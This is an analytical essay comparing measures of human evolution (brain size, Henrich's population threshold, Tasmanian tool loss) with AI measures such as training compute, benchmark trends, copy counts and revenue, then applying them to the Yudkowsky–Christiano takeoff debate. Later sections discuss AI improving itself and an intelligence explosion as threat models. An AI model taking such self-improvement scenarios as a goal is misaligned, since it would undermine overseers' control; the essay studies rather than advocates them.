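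1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1/(1 − *p*)

At 90% accuracy, the skill reaches 10 people on average, including the inventor. It reaches 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A skill that lasts longer gives people more time to improve it, so a small gain in accuracy might greatly increase how much a culture can retain.

This is still a smooth curve, and it looks steep partly because of the scale. Moving from 90% to 95% accuracy halves the error rate, and halving the error rate doubles the length of the chain from any starting accuracy. A real threshold appears if each person teaches two learners. The skill can then spread if accuracy is above 50%, but below that each holder produces fewer than one new holder on average and the skill dies out.

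Ngo thinks such effects could explain why other animals have so little culture, since advanced cultural skills may be of little use to a species that lacks other abilities. His very rough estimates are a 40% chance that this is the main explanation, a 45% chance that evolution did not select for those skills (partly because language is no use to a lone speaker), and a 15% chance that they were too complex to evolve.

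### Henrich's population threshold

The number of learners matters, as well as their accuracy. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled a group of *N* people who all try to copy its most skilled member. Most end up less skilled than the person they copy, but a few do better, by luck or experiment. If the group is large enough, at least one learner surpasses that person, and the next generation has someone more skilled to copy.

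In the model, learners copy an expert, and their most common skill level is *a* below the expert's. Their skill levels follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, and *b* measures how widely they vary. The average of this distribution is 0.577*b* above its most common value, so the average learner ends up at the expert's skill minus *a* plus 0.577*b*.

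The remaining question is how far the expert was above the group's average. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that one person's skill is below *x*, the chance that all *N* people are below it is *F*(*x*) multiplied by itself *N* times. For a Gumbel distribution, with most common value *m*, this gives

*F*(*x*) = exp(−exp(−(*x* − *m*)/*b*))

*F*(*x*)^*N* = exp(−exp(−(*x* − *m* − *b* ln *N*)/*b*))

The second line is the same curve moved up by *b* ln *N*, so the best of *N* people is expected to be that far above the average. Adding the gain from choosing the best person to the loss in copying gives the change in average skill per generation:

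change = *b* ln *N* − *a* + 0.577*b*

Skill accumulates when this is above zero, which requires

*N* > exp(*a*/*b* − 0.577)

The group needs about 616 learners if *a*/*b* is 7, but only about 227 if it is 6. A group of 400 would therefore slowly lose a skill with a ratio of 7, but would start to improve it if better teaching or memory lowered the ratio to 6, even if neither the group nor anyone's brain grew.

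In the terms of the common test, the model produces a break in growth rate, not a jump, when a group crosses the threshold. A group with 10% more people than the threshold gains about 0.1*b* per generation, and one with 10% fewer loses about as much. After 100 generations the two are about 20*b* apart, although the larger started with only about a fifth more people.

A shrinking population loses its hardest skills first. A pool of 4,000 learners can maintain skills with a ratio of up to 8.9, while a pool of 1,000 can maintain them only up to 7.5. People in the smaller pool may keep improving simple tools while losing complicated ones.

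Henrich developed the model to explain the history of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia 12,000 to 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, he says, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools, by contrast, became slightly finer.

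He estimates that Tasmania had about 4,000 people at European contact and a pool of 800 to 1,000 learners for any one craft, after leaving out children and allowing for a division of work between men and women. He also considers whether people dropped tools they didn't need on a cold, maritime island. The foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a similar but harsher climate and used nets, barbed spears, bows and sewn clothing. There were at least twice as many of them as Tasmanians, and they stayed in contact with groups further north.

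### The dispute over population size

Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009), in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, applied a similar idea to art, ornaments and complex tools. In their simulations, people first learn from a parent and may then learn from someone more skilled. The skill level a group can maintain depends on population density and movement between groups.

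Using genetic estimates of past population, they found that Europe, the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa had each reached roughly the same population density by the time their inhabitants began to behave in modern ways. A summary on Dienekes' anthropology blog (2009) adds that climate probably reduced African populations at about the time this behaviour temporarily disappeared there. If so, the model explains both the late start of modern behaviour and its temporary loss without a change in the brain. The model doesn't exclude such a change, and according to Stone Pages (2009), an archaeology news site, the team accepts that some biological change could have started the process.

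*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) rejects both models. They say bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that they were easy to make. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and shell necklaces, all of which were harder to make. A group that loses its best craftspeople can also compensate by practising more.

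Vaesen and colleagues also object that Powell's team tested the wrong prediction. In the model, skill should build up whenever a population grows, not only when it reaches the density that Europe had. They find clear mismatches between population growth and new behaviour in sub-Saharan Africa, southern Asia, northern and central Asia, and Australia. According to newer genetic estimates, modern behaviour appeared in Africa while the population was shrinking, and in Europe when the population there was at its lowest.

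They then looked for studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex technology, such as the risk of food shortage. Only two of the eight they found supported an effect of population size. Neither accounted for specialisation, which can produce more complex tools in larger societies for a different reason.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that most of these studies counted the wrong people. The theory concerns the number of people who share information, and a small group in regular contact with its neighbours may belong to a large pool. They also cite laboratory experiments in which larger or better-connected groups built up more skill. This defence is fair, but it makes the theory harder to refute. Unless researchers measure contact between groups independently, they can explain almost any mismatch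 by assuming that the pool was larger or smaller than the population.

The mathematical part of the dispute is about who copies whom. Vaesen and colleagues point out that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and that population size has no effect if they learn from nobody else. Henrich and colleagues answer that even a little copying of experts is enough for population size to matter. In their formula, if people copy the best person only a fraction *q* of the time, skill changes *q* times as fast, but the threshold stays the same.

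That answer depends on a generous assumption, because in the formula children who copy their parents lose nothing on average. If copying a parent is as inaccurate as copying an expert, everyone suffers the loss but only a fraction *q* benefits from the expert's lead. The condition then becomes

*N* > exp((*a*/*b* − 0.577)/*q*)

When *a*/*b* is 7 and half of all learning is from parents, the threshold rises from 616 people to about 380,000. So Vaesen and colleagues are right that the result is sensitive to how people learn. But this change makes large populations more important, as long as people sometimes copy experts.

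The evidence from Tasmania and early ornaments is too uncertain to establish that population size caused either pattern, but the experiments support the mechanism, at least in small groups over short periods.

### What caused the delay

People had brains of modern size about 300,000 years ago but began farming about 11,000 years ago, more than 11,000 generations later. This delay is useful for testing explanations of what made the population grow.

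Brain size is a poor explanation for the immediate cause of population growth. If a large brain were enough, populations should have grown soon after it appeared, including among Neanderthals. A later change in the brain's internal organisation could shorten the delay before populations grew, but not remove it. All living human populations can farm, so the necessary abilities probably existed before those populations first split, more than 100,000 years ago. A large brain may still have been necessary for everything that followed.

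Slow cultural growth explains the delay more naturally, because knowledge takes time to build up, especially in small populations. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, by Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), argues that small, isolated societies invent less and lose more of what they know. If inventions also support larger populations, then population and invention increase each other, and a long period of almost no growth needs no special cause.

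Henrich's thresholds alone can't account for a delay this long. A species of perhaps a million people would have passed a threshold of a few hundred learners unless its groups were very isolated or the important skills were far harder to copy. For a pool of a million people, the limiting value of *a*/*b* would be 14.4, twice the value in the example. The higher threshold of 380,000 is closer to the likely size of the early population, but it would require most of the species to share one pool of knowledge. Henrich and colleagues also cite present-day foragers who learn from wide networks. If ancient foragers did too, small pools are a weaker explanation for the delay.

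The dates when farming began suggest that climate mattered too. People in the Near East, China, New Guinea and the Americas took up farming independently, all within the last 11,000 years. If farming had depended only on local knowledge, the dates would probably be more scattered. A common explanation is that the ice-age climate was too dry and changeable for crops, and the air had too little carbon dioxide. The similar dates are slightly weaker evidence than they seem, because people reached the Americas and New Guinea late in human prehistory.

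But climate alone doesn't explain the start of farming either. Around 125,000 years ago, the world was about as warm as it is now for more than 10,000 years, and people with modern-sized brains were alive, but there is no sign that anyone farmed. By 40,000 years ago people had musical instruments, figurines and cave paintings, but the climate was cold again. A warm, fairly steady climate first coincided with a large stock of knowledge after the ice age. This favours an explanation that combines climate and culture, although a single earlier warm period is a weak test.

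Farming is the immediate cause of the later growth, but it can't explain why growth came so late, because farming's own late start also needs explaining. On Kremer's early figures, which are doubtful, the world population grew by only a quarter between 10,000 and 5000 BC, so farming did not raise population quickly everywhere.

Better evidence about contact between groups could help separate the effects of culture from those of climate. Archaeologists can often identify where a piece of stone came from, which shows how far people carried or traded it. If groups in the warm period 125,000 years ago were as widely connected as those at the end of the ice age, isolation would not explain why the earlier groups never farmed, and the explanation would have to be some other difference, such as what they knew about plants.

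## The AI quantities that correspond to each measure

To use human origins as evidence about AI, one has to decide which AI quantity corresponds to brain size, which to population, and so on. These are the closest candidates:

| Human measure | AI counterpart | Pattern so far |
|---|---|---|
| Brain size | Parameters or training compute | Steady, very fast growth |
| Cognitive ability | Test scores, or the length of task a system can complete | A break in growth rate in 2024, and jumps on some single tests |
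| Population | Number of copies running, multiplied by their speed | Too few estimates to tell |
| Ecological impact | Revenue, share of work and research done, resources used | Revenue growth has sped up |

The AI data series are much better dated than fossils, but most cover only a few years, so it can be hard to tell a lasting change from a few unusual months.

### Model size and training compute

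A language model stores what it has learned in parameters, adjustable numbers roughly analogous to the connections between neurons. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to set them. It is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data, so a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data takes 100 times the compute. Brain volume corresponds more closely to the number of parameters than to training compute, because training compute also includes the learning, which in people happens mostly after birth. But developers often keep parameter counts secret, so forecasters usually rely on compute.

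Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest models of 2025 if current trends continue. That means compute would grow about fourfold each year, doubling every six months. Epoch AI considers this feasible, and thinks the most likely causes of a change of pace are shortages of chips or power, a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, or AI taking over much of the research.

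Hominin brains took about seven million years to quadruple in volume, while training compute quadruples in a year. A fourfold increase doesn't mean the same thing in both cases, or AI would advance as much each year as hominin brains did in seven million. The comparison is therefore more useful for the shape of the curve than for its size. Brain volume and training compute have both grown fairly continuously.

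### Ability per system

Researchers can give old and new models the same tests, which nobody can do with extinct hominins. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score was about 126 in March 2023, 137 in September 2024 and 162 in June 2026.

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to the record-setting non-reasoning models and the record-setting reasoning models. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14, more than twice as fast.

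The two lines overlap for a few months, so it is also possible to check for a jump. In mid-September 2024, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the older one, or about nine months of progress at the older pace. By June 2026, it was about 18 points above where the older line would have been. Most of that 18-point gap therefore came from faster growth rather than the initial jump.

The cause of the change is less certain. Another analysis by Epoch AI dates it to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and finds that growth was 90% faster afterwards. Epoch AI also looked for a break in four measures of ability and found breaks in three. The exception was WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers have not focused on such conditions in recent training, which may explain why progress there didn't speed up. But the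 test has only about a year of earlier data, so Epoch AI could have missed a break.

Epoch's index has no natural zero, so a rise of 14 points can't be expressed as a percentage gain in ability. The time horizon is easier to interpret because its unit is working time. METR, which tests AI systems, gives models tasks that take skilled people a known length of time, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to the website Globaia, this length rose from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026. That is almost 15 doublings, or about one every six months. Epoch AI found another change of pace in October 2024, when growth became 40% faster.

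The result also depends on the success rate. METR publishes a second horizon for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out that it is always much shorter than the 50% horizon. Suppose a model has even odds of success on a 16-hour task, and its odds double each time the task length halves. Its odds are 2 to 1 at eight hours and 4 to 1 at four hours, so its 80% horizon is four hours. If a new model also had even odds at 16 hours, but its odds quadrupled with each halving, its 80% horizon would be eight hours. The 80% horizon would have doubled from one model to the next, while the 50% horizon stayed at 16 hours.

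METR is also running out of long enough tasks. In January 2026 it increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it still regards measurements above 16 hours as less reliable. A model that suddenly became able to do month-long tasks might score about the same as one that could only do 20-hour tasks. The series therefore can't rule out a jump among the newest models, just as a test that every chimpanzee fails can't show how far chimpanzees are behind humans. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem across the field, where models are improving faster than researchers can build tests and doubts about the tests' reliability are growing.

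### One model on several tests

A model can be far ahead of the trend on one test and close to it on another. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out by experiment. Players score higher if they use fewer actions. People can solve every game, but the best AI score at release was 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports 1.5% for that model, which Anthropic released in late May. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in late July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in early September.

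AI Impacts' formula requires a past rate, and the only one available is the rise from 0.5% to 1.5% in about two months. That could mean half a point a month, or a tripling every two months. The choice makes an enormous difference:

| Rise in the best score | Ahead of trend at half a point a month | Ahead of trend at a tripling every two months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% to 30.2%, late May to late July | 4.6 years | 3.5 months |
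| 30.2% to 62.7%, late July to early September | 5.3 years | none |

Two readings close to zero are a poor basis for either trend. None of these meets AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity, but that threshold suits technologies with long histories better than a test that was six months old.

Astra scored 167 on Epoch's index, where the trend for early September was 165.3. This put the model about six weeks ahead of the trend, well inside the range that Epoch expected for the next record. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that Astra performed about as well as OpenAI's previous model on Artificial Analysis's general index, but much better on the company's index of programming agents.

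Part of the explanation is that a broad index dilutes a large gain on one kind of task. The games' scoring may also turn gradual improvement into a sudden rise. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an almost binary pattern, in which a leading model that understands how a game works generally plays it about as efficiently as a person. A small improvement in working out rules could therefore turn many failures into good scores. In one set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even when they won.

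The score of 62.7% comes from a different set-up. ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, keeps only the notes that the model chooses to carry forward. A second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. Astra scored 99.9% with that harness. Better memory handling therefore added 37 points without any change in the model, more than the whole rise from July to September. Someone who saw only the two scores might wrongly infer that they came from different models.

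A later model shows the same unevenness. In the results table of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance projects, and no other listed model scores above 21.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, it scores 74.2% and the next best model scores 67.7%.

By the earlier rule, an important new ability should soon raise some broader measure. Epoch's index is broader than ARC-AGI-3, and Astra didn't move it far from its trend. This suggests a sudden gain in one kind of skill, though an index built mostly from other kinds of test could understate the value of learning an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities", but doesn't claim that it is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

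### Copies instead of births

The AI counterpart of population is the number of copies running at once multiplied by how fast each works. A copy that works ten times as fast as another does ten times as much in a day, so this measure is more like the total years of human life lived than a head count.

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimate that OpenAI had enough computing power for tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. One estimate for one company can't show whether the AI population is growing steadily or in jumps. It does show that the population became large before its members could do most human jobs. In human evolution, by contrast, modern-sized brains appeared hundreds of thousands of years before the population became large.

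Human populations and populations of AI copies differ most clearly in how they change. People multiply through births, and a useful mutation spreads only as its carriers leave more descendants. By a standard approximation, a mutation that gives its carriers 1% more surviving children takes about 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years, to spread through a breeding population of 10,000. Hardware limits the number of AI copies, but a developer can replace the model on existing machines almost immediately. OpenAI has already followed Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

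A developer can also run a very large number of copies from the first day, because training takes far more computing than running one copy. If training a model takes as much computing as running one copy for 100 million days, and the developer finishes training in 100 days, the same machines can then run a million copies. AI Impacts considers whether this would produce a discontinuity, under the headings "deployment scaling" and "train vs. test". The argument is that a developer with one AGI could soon have a huge number of them, which would suddenly increase the total amount of intelligence in the world.

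AI Impacts answers that the new copies would replace copies of something slightly worse, as is already normal for software. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but most of them already have a player that works nearly as well. Suppose a million copies of a model each do $100 worth of work a day, and a developer replaces them with copies of a model that does $105 worth. Total output rises by 5%, as it would with a billion copies, so copying can't create a jump in ability, though it can amplify one.

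This reply is persuasive as long as the older model was already doing the same work. Suppose a job has ten steps and an employer will use only a system that completes the whole job at least 90% of the time. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 82% of jobs, which is too few. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 90%, and could take over the job on every available machine within days. A small improvement then takes AI output on that job from nothing to its maximum. Total AI output across all jobs should grow more smoothly, because employers have different standards and people can check the work of less reliable systems.

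Cost also limits how many copies are worth running. Astra's best result on the standard harness cost about $26,000, or about $475 a game if the test still had the 55 games ARC Prize mentioned earlier in the year. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. Better models may therefore spread quickly to valuable work but slowly to low-paid work.

Copying also removes Henrich's threshold, the minimum number of learners that a skill needs to survive. A copied AI model has exactly the same abilities as the original, so the copying loss *a* is zero and even a single copy can preserve a skill. But identical copies vary less than people do, which reduces the gain from finding the best of many. And what one copy learns on the job doesn't reach the others unless the developer saves it in shared notes or uses it in training.

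### Revenue, work and resources

Ecological impact corresponds to AI's effects on the rest of the world. Of these, revenue has the best time series. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026.

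This apparent break in the growth rate may come from a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue had been growing about 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. Suppose one company starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the other starts with 10% and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has risen. Growth speeds up in the same way in Hanson's model of economic history. For AI as a whole, the acceleration lasts only if Anthropic keeps up its rate after it becomes the larger company, which Todd treats as an open question.

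Other measures of impact have limits that revenue doesn't. The share of firms that use AI resembles the land area early people occupied, because both can approach their maximum while most use is still light. AI's electricity use is more like the human share of plant growth, because it measures how much of a limited supply is taken. It can fall relative to output as hardware becomes more efficient.

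The share of AI research that AI does may matter most for takeoff, because it could speed up all the other series. It is also hard to measure from outside. Globaia reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed. A year at that pace would bring two years of progress at the old rate, which is a discontinuity of one year by AI Impacts' formula. METR warned that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal. Anthropic had also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing between capabilities and safety before METR reached any conclusions.

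Companies' own figures need at least as much caution. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people judge such things badly.

The amount of code produced is not a much better measure, because writing code is only part of research. Suppose, as in a simple case from the discussion of an analysis by METR researcher Thomas Kwa, that research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and coding takes half the time. Even if AI made coding instant, research could go only twice as fast. A company might produce far more than twice as much code by trying more ideas, but if good ideas were no more common, much of the extra code would add little. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions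 and conclusion.

### What corresponds to evolutionary time

All these growth rates use calendar time, which is right for judging how long people have to react. But calendar time is a doubtful counterpart of evolutionary time, because a year of AI development now involves far more computing and more researchers than it did a decade ago.

Training compute is one alternative. If it doubles every six months, Epoch's index rose by about 3 points per doubling before the reasoning models and has risen by about 7 per doubling since. The pace still more than doubles because each doubling of compute takes the same amount of time, much as each generation does when generation length is constant. The change would look smaller if compute had grown faster in the later period. Training compute also excludes the compute that reasoning models use while answering, which contributes to their better results.

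Research effort is the closest counterpart to years of human life lived. If effort doubled every year while the index rose by 14 points every year, each unit of effort would produce half as much as it had the year before. The index can rise steadily even as returns to effort fall, and if it accelerates, the only reason may be that more people or AI systems are doing research.

This matters for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each improvement makes the next come sooner. AI Impacts says this would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only slightly faster than the last, but growth might become so fast that it looked like one. It also notes that such feedback loops are common and rarely come to dominate. If AI systems did most of the research, progress per unit of effort might not speed up at all during an explosion, just as human population growth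 nearly stops accelerating when measured in years of life, though people would still see progress speed up in calendar time.

AI Impacts also distinguishes three uses of computing: searching for a design, training a system with that design, and running it. The human equivalents are natural selection, growing up and adult life. Training compute is therefore a better match for childhood than for evolution, and research effort is the nearest match for evolutionary time. The comparison is imperfect because researchers can plan ahead, borrow one another's designs and build on a model that someone has already trained, whereas every human child has to learn from the beginning.

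AI progress also comes in much larger steps than the growth of the human brain did. About 280,000 generations separate living people from the common ancestor with chimpanzees, and brain volume grew by a tiny fraction of a millilitre per generation on average. Between September 2024 and June 2026, only 13 reasoning models set a record on Epoch's index, about one every seven weeks, and each raised it by about two points on average. So users see even steady progress as a series of small jumps.

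## How the choice of measure settles the takeoff conclusion

An argument from human origins to an AI takeoff needs three premises:

1. Some human measure changed abruptly, or changed gradually.
2. Some AI quantity corresponds to that measure.
3. Whatever drove the human measure will also drive the AI quantity.

If all three are true, the AI quantity should follow the same pattern. People mostly argue about the first premise, but the third matters at least as much, because a trend is a poor guide once its cause has changed. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky gives the example of computer hardware, where human engineers took about 18 months to produce each new generation. If the engineers were AI systems that thought a million times as fast, they would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and there would be no reason to expect the next generation to take another 18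 months.

The conclusion depends on which measure goes into the first premise:

| Human measure | How it changed | AI quantity | Same cause? | Conclusion about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | Gradually, with changes of pace | Parameters or training compute | Probably not, since developers choose a model's size and pay for it | Weak case against a jump in model size |
| Cognitive ability | Nobody knows | Test scores or task length | Unknown | None |
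| Population | Much faster growth after farming began | Copies running, multiplied by speed | Mostly not, since copying replaces births | Weak case for a surge long after the ability appears |
| Ecological impact | Large and mostly late | Revenue, work done, resources used | Partly, since both depend on accumulated knowledge | Large effects could come late even if ability grows steadily |

Two people can agree on all the facts and still expect different things from AI, gradual progress if they start from brain size and an upheaval if they start from ecological impact. Yudkowsky similarly complains that, with historical comparisons in general, everyone picks a different "obvious" one and gets a different answer. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten article on his debate with Paul Christiano, calls this "reference class tennis". It adds that Yudkowsky himself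 often brings up chimpanzees, which someone who wants to avoid analogies should stop doing.

Some arguments pair the human measure from one row of the table with the AI quantity from another. They need a separate reason to connect the two.

### From human impact to a jump in ability

In *Surprised by Brains* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a believer and a sceptic, who have watched the universe from the start but never seen intelligence, arguing about what the first talking hominids will achieve. The sceptic says chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with these hominids, so they will be 95% as good at exchanging ideas. The believer replies that there may be "discontinuous returns on brain complexity", so a slightly better brain could achieve vastly more.

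Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) returned to the subject in a long online discussion, where Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment. An AI system with 95% of the necessary technology might therefore have little effect, and a slightly better one might transform the world shortly afterwards.

This reasoning goes from a gap in impact to a jump in what intelligence can do, but most of that gap opened long after the human brain reached its present size. People with modern-sized brains lived 300,000 years ago, and there is no sign that their numbers or their effect on other species jumped then. Yudkowsky also points out that chimpanzees don't get 10% of the way to the Moon. No human got that far until the 1960s either, so spaceflight is a bad measure of what a better brain contributed.

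Yudkowsky has a better defence, which doesn't depend on when human impact grew. Natural selection added a limited number of genes to an animal whose existing genes all suited an ape's way of life. The resulting brain evolved for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, yet it was general enough to design a nuclear power station. So some fairly small change in design must bring ability in many subjects at once. Yudkowsky accepts that the later advances also needed new ideas, but they could come so quickly because they didn't need a new kind of brain.

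This is a good argument that such designs exist, but not that anyone will reach them suddenly. There have been enough generations since the common ancestor with chimpanzees for a long series of small changes, and *Surprised by Brains* itself lists "many changes in sequence" as one possible explanation. Sharing 95% of a genome of three billion letters also still leaves 150 million letters that differ, although most of the differences probably have no effect.

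The believer in that dialogue also treats the growth of hominid brains as a sign that further increases in brain size became more and more valuable. The sceptic suggests sexual selection instead. The fossil evidence is mixed. Brains did grow faster in later species, but a constant pressure for larger brains fits the skulls poorly. At least one model also produces large brains as a by-product of selection on fertility. If that model is right, brain growth is not evidence that intelligence brought increasing returns.

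*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* ranks the ways of using a given amount of computing power to run minds. Running more minds would bring the smallest gain, running larger or faster ones a bigger gain, and running better-designed ones the biggest. Yudkowsky reasons that no number of chimpanzees could match one person's intellectual output. But over the last 100,000 years the brain's design has changed little, as far as anyone can tell, and nearly all the growth in human output has come from more people and better knowledge. Both observations could be true if adding minds helps only once their design is good enough. A rise in impact would then come from design, numbers and knowledge together, and nobody could tell from the total how much each contributed.

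### Thresholds and timescales

Yudkowsky also compares intelligence to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom causes others to split. After 10,000 rounds, the reaction is about 22,000 times weaker if each split causes 0.999 more on average, and about 22,000 times stronger if each causes 1.001 more. A tiny improvement in an AI system's ability to improve itself could make a similar difference.

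But growth just above the threshold is slow. At a factor of 1.001, the reaction takes about 690 rounds to double. In a reactor, this growth can look sudden because each round lasts a small fraction of a second. If each round of AI improving AI took a month, the same factor would give a doubling time of 58 years. At a factor of 1.5, the doubling time would be less than two months. So crossing the threshold changes the growth rate but doesn't make the level jump, and how sudden the change seems depends on the length of a round and how quickly the factor moves past 1.

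Christiano thinks the factor would change slowly enough for people to notice. He argues that years before any system could improve itself explosively in a day, another could do so in a month, and that this earlier system would take off first. Yudkowsky replies that people went from being mediocre at improving their mental tools to building AI in about 10,000 years, which is almost nothing on an evolutionary timescale. He thinks the corresponding period for AI might be about a month.

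Such conversions from evolutionary time to AI time depend heavily on the starting date. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* offers one, which it calls "very unlikely and forced", that matches the 500 million years since the Cambrian period to the history of AI research since 1955. On that scale, the seven million years since the split from chimpanzees correspond to about one year. They would correspond to nearly eight years if the comparison started with the first primates, perhaps 65 million years ago, and to six weeks if it started with the origin of life, about four billion years ago. None of these starting dates is clearly the right one.

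### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano accepts that human impact rose very quickly but rejects the third premise. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his reasons. Natural selection doesn't favour a skill just because distant descendants will need it. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing their knowledge to the next generation, even though the group gains a lot. Evolution might therefore have left apes a few simple changes away from being much better at technology or culture. When circumstances changed and natural selection began to favour these skills, they could improve very fast.

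The Astral Codex Ten article compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it creates one, sales rise from almost nothing to millions overnight, only because the company had neglected something obvious. AI developers try to make their systems useful from the start, so Christiano expects usefulness to improve gradually.

The population figures give his account some support. Natural selection roughly favours reproductive success, and before 10,000 BC the human population grew by less than 0.02% per generation. The new abilities therefore brought no visible jump in population for a very long time. But population is an imperfect test, because a limited food supply can hold it steady even while people become much more capable.

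Christiano also argues that his explanation limits how much anyone can learn from the human case. Suppose someone who hasn't yet looked at human evolution thinks there is a 20% chance that intelligence naturally comes in jumps and, if it doesn't, a 40% chance that evolution's neglect of useful skills would produce a jump in human impact anyway. The jump in impact is then at most 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times as likely if intelligence comes in jumps as if it doesn't, so learning that the jump happened should raise the 20% to at most 38%. If the 40% were 5% instead, the limit would be 83%.

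Much of the disagreement is about how plausible Christiano's explanation was before anyone needed it to account for an awkward case. Yudkowsky thinks theories that explain away such cases often don't deserve much initial confidence. He also objects that a difference between evolution and AI development doesn't make AI progress smooth, and that Christiano would need to explain how investment in AI turns into ability and then into impact. But he concedes that a process aimed at generality should produce a somewhat different curve from one that reached it by accident.

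He is right that rejecting the third premise isn't enough to establish a gradual takeoff. If evolution and AI development have different causes, human origins support neither forecast. Christiano's expectation of a gradual takeoff then has to rest on other evidence, mainly the history of technology. The Astral Codex Ten article puts his probability of a fast takeoff at about a third.

### Whether developers could also miss something

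In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo divides Christiano's reply into two claims. One is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, which Ngo considers 50% likely. The other is that AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement, which he considers 30% likely. If the two claims are independent, there is a 15% chance that both are true.

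Developers have overlooked important ideas before. Ngo's example is neural networks, which researchers neglected after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. Developers also set up a training process that adjusts a modern AI system's parameters, rather than designing the details themselves, and they don't fully understand the result. If they reward whatever is easiest to measure, training may fail to produce more useful abilities, much as natural selection did.

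In an Alignment Forum discussion of Ngo's first claim, one commenter objects that he is comparing the wrong things, because the goal matters, not how skilfully anyone pursues it. On this view, even developers as clumsy as evolution would make continuous progress if they kept judging their systems by usefulness. The commenter adds that better understanding can lead to more jumps, as it did with nuclear weapons.

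The response asks why other animals lack even simple forms of culture. Culture may have been useful to them but failed to evolve, or it may be of little use until an animal's other abilities are close to human. In the second case, selecting for usefulness might not make progress smooth, because the early stages of the new ability would bring almost no benefit.

Growing computing power could also make a late discovery more disruptive. Suppose a new idea improves an AI system as much as tripling its training compute would. If compute grows fourfold a year, the idea adds about nine and a half months of progress at once, whether developers find it early or late. But some ideas may help larger systems more. If the same idea is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute by the time developers find it, it adds about 20 months of progress. Ngo thinks AI may have moved towards this second pattern,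 as researchers rely less on specialist knowledge and more on computing power.

The reasoning models of 2024 are a useful test of Ngo's and Christiano's views. Training a model to work through a problem at length before answering sounds simple in hindsight, but companies had been selling language models for several years before OpenAI released one trained this way. On Epoch AI's index, the new models began about nine months ahead of the old trend and then improved more than twice as fast. The delay supports Ngo's view that developers miss things. But the initial jump was small, as Christiano would expect, and most of the gain came from the faster improvement that followed.

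Ngo also gives a reason why AI's economic effects might grow more smoothly than its abilities. A person can make up for what an AI system lacks, so a system that does nine parts of a ten-part job may still be valuable. An animal without an essential skill gets no such help. AI Impacts similarly argues that machines need not replace people all at once, since new technology can usually work alongside them, though less efficiently.

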